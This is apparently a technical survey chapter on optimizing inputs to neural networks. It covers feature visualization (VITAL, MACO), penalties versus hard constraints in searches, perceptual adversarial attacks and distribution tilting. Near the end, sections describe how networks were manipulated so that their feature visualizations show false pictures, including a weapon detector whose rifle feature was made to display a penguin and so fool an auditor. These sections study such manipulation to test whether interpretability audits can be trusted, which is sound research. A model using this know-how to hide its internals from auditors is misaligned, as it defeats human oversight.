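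The method compares each channel separately. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1, 4 and 2 at four positions of the generated image, and that sorting each reference's values from lowest to highest and then averaging across references gives 0, 0, 1 and 6. The method sorts the generated values into 1, 2, 4 and 5, pairs them in order with the reference averages and computes the mean squared difference, (1 + 4 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.75. Sorting removes the positions but keeps the number of high values, so an image that repeats a dog's eye twenty times has too many of them and gets a large penalty. Görgün and colleagues add small smoothness and norm penalties to remove the remaining noise.

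They compared VITAL with MACO on five networks, using three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentages of images assigned to the intended class by the network itself and by CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions.

| Network | Itself: MACO | Itself: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
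| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The CLIP results are more informative, since the network will almost certainly give a class label to an image that matches its own statistics for that class. MACO does much worse here than in Fel and colleagues' tests, where other classifiers recognized 48 to 97 percent of its images, so some of the gap probably comes from the set-up. On ResNet50, VITAL also had a far better FID than MACO, 58.8 against 360.7. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, had an even better FID of 35.8, but CLIP recognized only 29.9 percent of its images.

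In a study, 58 participants rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image of an inner unit matched the patches that activate it most, and described an image in their own words without any hint. VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the third, the median similarity between the description and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

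### Whether the reference images supply the answer

VITAL's images of a zebra unit look like zebras, but its references were photographs of zebras. A critic can object that the method reproduces what the researcher supplied and reveals little about the network. The second part of the user study is open to this objection because images score higher when they resemble the patches that the method imitates.

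Changing the references tests the objection. When the references were photographs from the test set, which the network had not seen in training, CLIP still recognized 61.6 percent of the ResNet50 images, down from 66.6 percent. The method therefore does not depend on particular training images, though it could still depend on their subject. Adding photographs from other classes to the references lowered CLIP's rate to 61.0 percent with 5 such photographs, 56.2 with 10 and 47.3 with 20. When Görgün and colleagues chose references without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent. These results show that the subject of the picture comes from the references.

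The network still affects which parts of the subject appear. For inner units, VITAL multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, so grass behind a bird has little effect on the picture for a beak unit. With the same weighting, the picture for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed mainly the cap and its colour, whereas the unweighted picture showed the whole mushroom. The weighted picture is less recognizable but more informative about the classifier.

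Measured activations also support the method. For 90 inner units of ResNet50, VITAL's images activated the unit slightly more on average than the 50 real images that activate it most, although the search never maximized activation directly. MACO's images activated the units much less than those real images did. VITAL's images therefore contain something the units respond to, but the reference images were also chosen for activating the units strongly, and we can't tell from the comparison which part of an image is responsible.

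The best evidence that people learn about a network from the pictures comes from a second study, in which 42 participants predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. For inner units, 95.2 percent of answers were correct with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with the Fourier method. VITAL's advantage was much smaller than in the ratings. The study had no group that saw the reference patches themselves, so it does not show whether the synthesized picture adds anything to them.

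### Smooth search and a visible price

A penalty lets the search pass through unrealistic inputs on the way to a realistic one. For images, a differentiable R contributes to every gradient step, and the search has no boundary at which to stall. For text, the benefit is less certain. Changing "the dog barks" to "the dogs bark" one word at a time still requires an ungrammatical intermediate sentence, and a large λ can make the search reject that sentence in favor of other candidates. Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem for words made of two tokens. EPO reduces the problem because it can keep a prompt under a low λ that would be too strange to keep under a high one.

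The trade-off curve is the stronger argument for soft penalties. A cut-off at 6 returns one "dog" prompt. The curve also shows that a much more natural prompt already makes "dog" the most likely next word, and that going beyond the cut-off would gain little. A hard constraint gives this information only if the researcher repeats the search with several limits.

Researchers who report a single weight often choose it by looking at the results. Görgün and colleagues, for instance, examined sample pictures to see the effects of different layers and penalties, and weighted the layers differently in different networks. If a unit responds to a texture that no photograph contains, raising λ until the picture looks natural will remove the evidence of that response. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the rule for λ before they see any results, and by dividing f by the unit's highest activation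 on real data so that the same weight has roughly the same effect for every unit.

A search can also exploit the mean, which dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token, especially in longer texts. Compared with an average token, one with a probability of 1 in 50,000 raises the mean cross-entropy of a twelve-token prompt by 0.59, but that of a 100-token prompt by only 0.07. With λ = 1, the penalty rises by the same amounts, so the unlikely token adds about an eighth as much to the longer prompt's penalty. Using the sum instead of the mean would remove this difference, but it would penalize long prompts more even for ordinary words.

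Other shortcuts are fluent, so raising λ would not reliably prevent them. Graham and colleagues had EPO rewrite one sentence of a story so that a chosen word became the likely continuation. In 8 of 20 stories they inspected, EPO inserted that word into the sentence. In another story, about a healthcare plan, the chosen word was "rash", meaning hasty, and EPO added "shingles", which evokes the skin condition instead. Banning the chosen word prevents the first kind of shortcut, as it did for "dog", but someone has to read the prompts to catch the second.

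## When a constraint and a penalty give the same answer

A search can cap an input's unrealism R(x) at a limit r, or it can subtract λR(x) from the target score f(x). In some problems, every limit has a matching λ that leads to the same input, so the choice between the two methods is a matter of convenience. In others, the best input under some limits is not the best under any λ.

### Lagrange multipliers

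Suppose the target score is 3a + 4b and the vector (a, b) may have a length of at most 1. The best point lies on the edge of the allowed disc in the direction of the gradient (3, 4). That is (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 5. A search with the penalty λ(a² + b²) has no edge to stop at. It ends where both derivatives of the penalized score are zero:

a = 3/(2λ), b = 4/(2λ)

With λ = 2.5 this is again (0.6, 0.8).

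The matching weight is called the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. At the best point on the edge, no small move raises the score without also raising the unrealism. For smooth functions this means that the two gradients point the same way:

∇f(x) = λ∇R(x)

In the example, ∇f is (3, 4) and ∇R is (1.2, 1.6), so the multiplier λ is 2.5. λ is also the rate at which the best score rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit on a² + b² from 1 to 1.01 raises the best score by about 0.025, which is 2.5 times the increase in the limit. If the best input overall already satisfies the limit, the multiplier is zero.

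For any penalty weight λ, some hard limit gives the same answer. Let x* be the best input in the penalized search. An input at least as realistic as x* has no larger penalty, so if it also had a higher score, its penalized score would be higher than that of x*, which is impossible. Therefore x* is also the best input under the limit r = R(x*).

Going from a limit to a matching weight generally requires a convex problem, in which R curves upwards and f is linear or curves downwards. Even then, the penalized problem may have other solutions besides the constrained one. If the penalty in the example is λ times the length, instead of its square, the matching weight is 5, and every point on the ray from the origin through (0.6, 0.8) ties for the best score. A smaller weight sends the search off to infinity, and a larger one returns the origin.

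### Prompts that no weight selects

Searches over text are not convex. Suppose a search has only three prompts to choose from:

| Prompt | Unrealism | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

If unrealism may be at most 6, B wins. Under a penalty with weight λ, the penalized scores are 0 for A, 4 − 5λ for B and 10 − 10λ for C. B matches or beats A only if λ is at most 0.8, and it matches or beats C only if λ is at least 1.2, so no weight selects B. C wins for every λ below 1 and A for every λ above 1, so a tiny change in λ near 1 can move the result from one extreme to the other. On a plot of score against unrealism, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a penalty proportional to unrealism can't select a point below such a line.

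The trade-off curve that EPO estimates can have the same gap. Two neighbouring "dog" prompts had cross-entropies of 5.83 and 8.81 and scores of 3.59 and 4.57. Under a cross-entropy limit of 8, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 8 and a score of 4.2 would beat the more fluent of the two. But no penalty weight would select it, so EPO would discard it even if it tried more weights.

A penalty with a different shape can help. If the search penalizes the square of the unrealism, the penalties for the three prompts are 0, 25λ and 100λ, and the search selects B for any λ between 0.08 and 0.16. A hinge penalty, λ · max(0, R − 6), applies only to the excess over the limit, and with it the search selects B for any λ above 1.5. ADAPT uses a hinge penalty. A hinge is easier to tune, but the researcher has to choose a limit first, just as with a constraint.

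### The argument against fixed penalties

In *Position* (2025, revised October 2026), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about training networks, which means searching over weights, and the requirement may be a fairness limit or a maximum size. Their mathematics also applies to optimizing inputs.

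Their main example minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the solution is the largest x allowed, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6 this is x = 0.644, and the gradient condition gives a multiplier of 0.75. But the penalized objective, cos x + 0.75 sin x, is at its maximum there, with a value of 1.25, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. Whatever the weight, the penalized search ends either at 0, which gives up all the improvement the constraint allows, or at π/2, which violates the constraint.

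Their second argument is that penalties are laborious to tune. A weight determines how strongly a violation is penalized but doesn't specify the level to be reached, so developers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or less, and the other six pushed it to 75 percent or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment. It reached an accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows only that tuning is laborious.

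Another objection to a fixed penalty is that it makes it easy to relax a requirement quietly. Anyone can check a result against a stated limit, but not against a penalty weight such as 0.3, which doesn't specify which results are acceptable.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The simplest way to adjust the weight is to raise it while the input breaks the limit and lower it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(R(x) − r))

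where η sets the speed of adjustment. This costs little. In two timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues, it added about 5 percent and under 2 percent to a training run, whereas finding a fixed weight that left about half of a network's parameters active took seven runs. But the simple rule fails on the cosine example. For any given λ the search heads for one end of the range, the weight reacts too late, and the two swing back and forth without settling.

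A penalty on the squared excess would damp these swings. However, *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on augmented Lagrangian training, notes that a fixed penalty of this kind does not guarantee that the violation falls below a chosen threshold. In the disc example, a search that subtracts 10 times the squared excess of a² + b² over 1 ends at a length of 1.057, because the penalty is almost flat just outside the disc.

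The augmented Lagrangian method combines the two terms. As long as λ + c(R(x) − r) is positive, it searches for the x that maximizes

f(x) − λ(R(x) − r) − (c/2)(R(x) − r)²

and then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + c(R(x) − r))

If an input is far enough inside the limit that λ + c(R(x) − r) is negative, the method replaces the two penalty terms with a small constant, which is the same for all such inputs. In the disc example with c = 20 and a starting λ of 0, the first search ends at a length of 1.057, and λ rises to 2.36. The second search ends at a length of 1.003, and further rounds bring λ to 2.5 and the length to 1. The method also works for the three prompts. With a limit of 6, c = 1 and λ = 0, prompt C loses 8 points and ends with 2, so prompt B wins with 4.

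In the cosine example with ε = 0.6, any c above about 2 changes the right answer from a local maximum of the objective to a local minimum, where a minimizing search can settle. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent method and recovered arcsin ε at every limit they tried. However, the method is guaranteed to converge to a well-behaved solution of a smooth problem only if the search starts near it, and the search may start near a poor solution instead. The convergence theorem also does not cover text, because there is no smooth path between candidate texts.

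### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice when a quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. This is a strong objection to hard constraints on optimized inputs. A loan application whose instalment does not match its amount is invalid, and a search should never return it. But a prompt does not become invalid when its cross-entropy passes 6, the limit that Thompson and colleagues used. A strict cut-off can reject a prompt at 6.01 that scores much higher than any prompt below the limit.

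The argument that penalty weights take too much compute to tune is also weaker for inputs, because each trial is a short search instead of a full training run, and EPO tries eight weights at once. The researcher can then measure how unrealistic each result is and keep those below a chosen limit. This still misses prompts like B, but the researcher doesn't have to tune the weight blindly.

Defenders of fixed penalties also often argue that constrained methods can oscillate and have settings of their own, such as c. Ramirez and colleagues agree that this is a difficulty but reply that a penalty just moves it into the choice of λ. They also acknowledge that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness. Similarly, a search for inputs may find one that satisfies the limit on R but is unrealistic in a way that R does not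 measure.

They advise enforcing requirements directly, by projection or reparameterization, where the allowed set has a convenient form, and using adaptive multipliers in large problems where it does not.

### Two attacks under one perceptual limit

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared the two approaches on photographs. Both attacks search for an altered image that a classifier mislabels but that stays within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, measured using AlexNet.

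The first attack uses projected gradient ascent. An exact projection is hard to compute because the allowed region is not convex, so the attack repeatedly estimates how fast the distance changes and corrects the image until it is inside the region.

The other, called the Lagrangian attack, subtracts a hinge penalty from the loss:

loss − λ · max(0, distance − limit)

The Lagrangian attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full search. If the image ends outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by 10 before searching again, for five searches in all. If the image is still outside after the last search, the attack applies the same projection as the first attack. It therefore searches with a soft penalty but returns only images that satisfy the hard constraint.

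The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against classifiers trained to resist them, and the share of image pairs that people called different after seeing the original and the altered image for one second each.

| LPIPS limit | Projection: success | Projection: noticed | Lagrangian: success | Lagrangian: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.9% | 7% | 76.5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 9% | 98.4% | 27% |
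| 1 | 91.8% | 25% | 100.0% | 45% |

Both attacks are ways of solving the same constrained problem, so they would succeed equally often if their searches were perfect. The gap of about 30 points at the two smaller limits shows how much the projection attack missed. Anyone who used only that attack would have thought the classifier considerably more robust than it was.

But the Lagrangian attack's changes were also easier to notice under the same limit, so inputs that obey the same limit on a realism measure can still differ in how realistic they are. It is fairer to compare the projection attack at a limit of 1 with the Lagrangian attack at 0.5, because people noticed about a quarter of the changes in both cases. The difference in success rates is then much smaller, with 91.8 percent for the projection attack and 98.4 percent for the Lagrangian attack.

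How an attack projects can matter as much as whether it uses a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a cruder projection, which moves the image in a straight line towards the original until it is inside the limit. Against one robust classifier, the projection attack reduced accuracy to 45.2 percent with this method and 28.7 percent with the usual one, while the Lagrangian attack reduced it to 4.2 and 2.4 percent. The Lagrangian attack lost most of its advantage when the attacked classifier itself measured the distance, under a limit of 0.25. It did slightly better than the projection attack with the straight-line method (39.6 against 43.3 percent accuracy) and slightly worse with the usual one (53.8 against 49.7 percent). The large gap in the table may therefore depend on which network measures the distance.

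For training, Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version of the attack that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search and skips the final projection. They ruled it out for evaluation because its images can fall outside the limit. On CIFAR-10, training without projection at a limit of 0.4 gave results close to training with projection at 0.5, so skipping the projection had about the same effect as raising the limit by a quarter.

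### Cutting off or reweighting a distribution

The gap in the three-prompt example closes if the search may return a mixture of prompts. Choosing A 40 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time gives an average unrealism of 6 and an average score of 6, which beats B's score of 4. Both averages are linear in the mixing probabilities, so the problem becomes convex and a matching penalty weight exists. But the limit then holds only on average, and C exceeds it every time the search returns C.

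Zhou and colleagues study this kind of choice for feature visualization, where a researcher may want a set of images instead of just one. They compare two ways of turning the distribution of natural images, p, into a distribution of images that activate a unit. Truncation keeps only the images whose activation s(x) exceeds a threshold m and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Exponential tilting, the reweighting by exp(βs(x)) from the previous section, keeps every image but makes strongly activating ones more likely.

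The hard rule here applies to activation. Every image in the truncated set must activate the unit strongly, while the tilted set only has to reach a target activation on average. Under either rule, the method stays as close as possible to natural images. The searches discussed so far do the reverse, limiting unrealism and maximizing activation, so this comparison does not show that a soft penalty on unrealism works better than a hard limit.

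Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from the new distribution q. Suppose that activations of natural images follow a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 2 keeps 2.3 percent of the images. Their mean activation is 2.37, and the KL divergence is −log 0.0228 = 3.78. Tilting with β = 2.37 shifts the bell curve to the right by 2.37 without changing its width. The mean activation is the same, but the KL divergence is only 2.37²/2 = 2.82.

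Zhou and colleagues prove that at equal mean activation, tilting never has a larger divergence than truncation, because tilting gives the smallest divergence of any distribution that reaches that mean. The problem is convex, so a penalty gives the same answer as the constraint on the mean. Maximizing the mean activation minus 0.42 times the divergence gives the same tilted distribution, since 0.42 is 1/2.37.

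Every image in the truncated set is an ordinary sample from p, and the divergence of 3.78 reflects only how rare such images are. Tilting's smaller divergence therefore does not mean that each of its images looks more natural. Tilting achieves it by including weaker examples, and about 35 percent of the tilted distribution lies below the threshold of 2. Truncation is the better rule for someone who wants every image to activate the unit strongly.

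Zhou and colleagues' stronger objection to truncation is that its result depends heavily on the threshold. In the normal example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 removes 21 percent of the images in the set. Tilting the distribution enough to produce the same rise in mean activation changes it by only 3.5 percent in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If the barely activating images differ in subject from the rest, a small change in the threshold can change what the unit seems to detect.

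They tested these predictions on two-dimensional artificial data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. For each target, they tuned both methods to give the same mean score. All distances in the table are total variation distances.

| Mean score | From the data: truncated | From the data: tilted | After raising the target by 0.08: truncated | After raising the target by 0.08: tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
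| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Tilting stayed closer to the data and changed less in every case, though at a mean of 5 the difference in stability was small.

Tilting is harder than truncation with real photographs. A researcher can truncate a dataset by sorting it, but reweighting a finite dataset with a large β gives nearly all the weight to a few images. At β = 1, a photograph with an activation 5 higher than the next one's gets 148 times as much weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample from a guided diffusion model, so their images are synthetic, unlike the photographs that truncation returns.

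The test on DINOv3 compared three methods at similar activations on 100 features: the paper's own sampler (mean activation 16.2), MACO (16.5) and DiffExplainer (15.3), which searches over the prompt vectors of an image generator. Four people's ratings favoured the sampler over MACO. Two language models rated the images on the same scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5.4 gave the sampler 2.90, MACO 2.09 and DiffExplainer 2.14, and a Gemini model gave them 3.09, 2.57 and 1.90. The sampler also scored highest on an automatic measure of image quality, with 0.58 against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second measure it was almost level with DiffExplainer, at 6.78 against 6.75.

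These results support the sampler as a method for making clear pictures, but they don't test tilting against truncation. The four photographs that most activated each feature served only to set the target activation, and the raters did not score them. The sampler also uses a different image model and search method from the other two methods, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of its lead comes from the reweighting.

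## Artifacts in pictures of what a network detects

A picture that people rate as clear can still mislead them about the unit. An artifact is a property of an optimized input that comes from the search or its realism prior rather than from how the model treats real inputs. For example, the grass in the picture for the "lawn mower" unit is an artifact if it came from the generator and the unit responds just as strongly to photographs of lawn mowers without grass. If removing the grass from photographs weakens the response, the grass is a real finding.

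A property can look odd without being an artifact. A unit may respond to a fine texture that occurs in photographs but that people overlook, and a picture of that texture would be correct even though it looks meaningless. Conversely, a sensible-looking picture of a dog would be wrong if the unit did not respond to dogs in photographs.

The word "artifact" also has a wider use. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares artifacts of deep learning to lens flares, which can be useful for prediction even though they come from the camera rather than the scene. If a unit responds to lens flares in real photographs, a flare in its optimized picture correctly shows what the unit detects, even though the flare is an artifact of photography.

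### A circuit that fakes the picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's picture has nothing to do with its ordinary behaviour. They started from Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and picked two units of its last layer, F for feathers and D for donuts. They then added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a feature-visualization search. Three further units combine these outputs:

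B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, a photograph (E = 1) gives B = 0, C = 8 and A = F = 8. A synthesized image (E = 0) gives B = 3, C = 0 and A = D = 3. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search that maximizes A follows the gradient of D and ends on a picture of a donut.

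The trick depends on how well E can tell the two kinds of image apart. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthesized images, and it classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. The task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. When they gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, each unit displayed the picture that belonged to a different unit, but accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. By replacing D with a filter that stores a painting, they could also make a unit display the Mona Lisa.

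A second method needs no detector. Synthesized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for every training photograph and switch on only at higher activations. These silent units then guide the optimization that produces each picture. The pictures for all 512 units of one layer became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

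Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Both manipulations do this, and the donut is entirely an artifact. The manipulations don't show that ordinary networks contain anything similar, and anyone who inspected the architecture could find the added parts.

### Gradient Slingshots

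Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect without adding any parts. They fine-tune the network so that, between the search's usual starting points and a chosen target image q*, the unit's activation is close to

f(q) = C − (γ/2) ‖q* − q‖²

Here q is the image in the coordinates the search uses, and C and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(q* − q), which points straight at the target. With a step size of ε, each step covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about 35 percent remains after ten steps. A second term in the fine-tuning loss keeps the network's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

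The two terms compete. For the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues used a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball as the target. At a good setting, the unit's pictures took on the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, though not the layout of the photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. Giving the manipulation much more weight cut accuracy to 52.1 percent without bringing the pictures any closer to the target.

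They also simulated a failed audit, using a weapon detector they had trained on data with assault rifles labelled as harmless. In the original model, the picture for the assault-rifle feature clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor could have traced the fault. After they manipulated the model, the picture showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly.

Real photographs exposed this manipulation. None of the 100 test images that most strongly activated the rifle feature showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, only one of the top 100 images showed a Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so an auditor who looked at only the top photograph would have been misled.

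Even a larger set of photographs can fail as a check. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned AlexNet so that both the synthesized pictures and the most strongly activating photographs changed completely. Yet in one layer, the ranking of all photographs by activation changed relatively little. The new top photographs do activate the units, so they are not artifacts, but they mislead because a few extreme examples need not resemble the rest of what a unit responds to.

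### A check on ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unmanipulated networks have the same problem by comparing how Inception-V1 processes synthesized pictures and photographs. They reasoned that a good picture for a cat unit should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They used last-layer units because each stands for a known class, and made ten pictures for each of ten random classes with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

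For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then rescaled it so that photographs of different classes score 0 on average and photographs of the same class score 1:

similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and a synthesized cat picture, the similarity is 0.1.

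The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network. Inside these layers, a synthesized cat picture resembled cat photographs no more than photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

They also tested whether a change of dataset alone would produce such a gap. As new baselines, they used two other collections of photographs, one made up entirely of classes that ImageNet lacks. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than synthesized pictures resembled ImageNet photographs. But both photographs in each comparison came from the same collection, so a harder control would compare, for example, a photograph of a cat with a drawing of one.

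The layout of the pictures may also affect the score. The correlation covers every position in a layer, more than 800,000 values in the largest, so a picture that repeats a cat's face all over could score low even if it contained the right features. The check is therefore good evidence that Inception-V1 processes these pictures unusually, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong features.

Passing the check would not show that a picture is free of artifacts either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is an artifact.

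### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is highest and lowest gives little information about its values elsewhere. Suppose a unit's activation depends on one number x between 0 and 1, and a perfect search finds a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The activation might stay near 0 until x = 0.99 and then rise sharply, or it might rise almost to 1 by x = 0.01 and then increase slowly. At x = 0.5 the activation is near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second, but the search returns the same result in both.

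Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is always wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no rule for predicting activations from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for every function in a class and every such rule, the class contains a function with the same extremes on which the rule errs by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks, for trained neural networks and even for functions that only increase or only decrease. For these classes, the extremes do not even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They guarantee exact prediction only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

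This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such functions. They found a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people did better on units where the search's first steps turned less sharply (a correlation of −0.36), but a measure of the whole path's straightness showed no relation to how well they did.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to the real photographs that activate a unit most. Keeping the search perfectly on-distribution would therefore not remove the problem, because a unit can respond to many inputs that look nothing like the one that activates it most.

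### Predicting a unit's response from its pictures

Experiments with people can test how far real units are from this worst case. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit of Inception-V1, either synthesized pictures or real photographs, and asked them which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least.

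The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which makes the task easy. Photographs may also have an unfair advantage as references, because they share a style with the photographs in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a network behaves on natural inputs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that should favor synthesized pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had argued that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, synthesized pictures should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann and colleagues made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered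 a 90 by 90 pixel square in each copy. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more.

| Study | Reference images | None | Synthesized | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 9 highest and 9 lowest | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | 9 highest and 9 lowest | not tested | 72% | 91% |
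| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | 1 highest | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 50 people per group | 9 highest | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The last figure for photographs also covers photographs blurred everywhere except the key patch, and a mixture of photographs and synthesized pictures. Every kind of reference helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruited participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

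The studies contradict the claim that synthesized pictures isolate causes better than photographs do, at least for this method and network. People who saw the synthesized pictures still did better than people who saw no pictures. Newer methods such as VITAL may work better.

### Solving the task by elimination

People may answer some trials of the two-photograph task correctly without understanding what activates the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a later version of the task with two other networks. It replaced the most activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images should reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50 percent.

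Participants chose correctly in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and in 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. They could still see the least activating images, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled them. If those images all show corn, for instance, the answer is probably the photograph without corn.

An earlier study found the ResNet-50 easier to interpret, with 83 percent correct answers against 80 percent for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, however, the transformer is ahead, at about 26 points above baseline against 23 for the ResNet-50.

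The control casts less doubt on the comparison between synthesized pictures and photographs. People reached 60 percent at most by elimination, well below the 82 and 92 percent that Borowski and colleagues measured, though on a different network. Elimination may be easier with least activating photographs than with synthesized ones, which could explain part of the 10-point gap. But photographs also had an 8-point lead when people saw only one highly activating image and couldn't use elimination. The task with covered photographs had no least activating references either.

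### From "off-distribution" to "does not explain"

Critics often argue that a synthesized picture cannot explain a unit's normal behaviour because it is off-distribution. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The picture is unlike any real input.
2. The network therefore processes it differently from real inputs.
3. If the network processes a picture differently, the picture reveals nothing about how the unit responds to real inputs.
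4. So the picture does not explain the unit's normal behaviour.

A small classifier can separate the pictures from photographs almost perfectly, so the pictures are almost certainly unlike real inputs. This doesn't show that the network processes them differently. A classifier could probably also learn to spot photographs with a faint watermark, and another network might process those almost as usual. For Inception-V1, the similarity check provides some separate evidence of different processing.

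A synthesized picture can be informative even if the network processes it differently from a photograph. People who saw only synthesized pictures predicted responses to photographs with 82 percent accuracy, so the pictures must contain information about those responses. A drawing and a photograph of a cat may activate different early edge and texture units but the same later unit, because both show pointed ears.

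A network can respond to synthesized images in ways that it never responds to photographs, so nobody can tell from a picture alone what a unit detects in real inputs. Feature visualization is therefore not enough by itself to audit a model that someone else has trained. The search still shows that this particular image activates the unit by the measured amount, and the image can still suggest hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

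### Recognizable pictures from adversarially trained networks

One reply to the critics is that the fault lies with the networks and not with the search. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 to do well on the worst small change to each image:

minimize over the weights: the average of max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

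They then maximized single units in the layer before the output, with no realism prior. The search produced recognizable patterns, and each unit gave the same pattern whether the search began from noise or a photograph. The patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the same search produced images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image.

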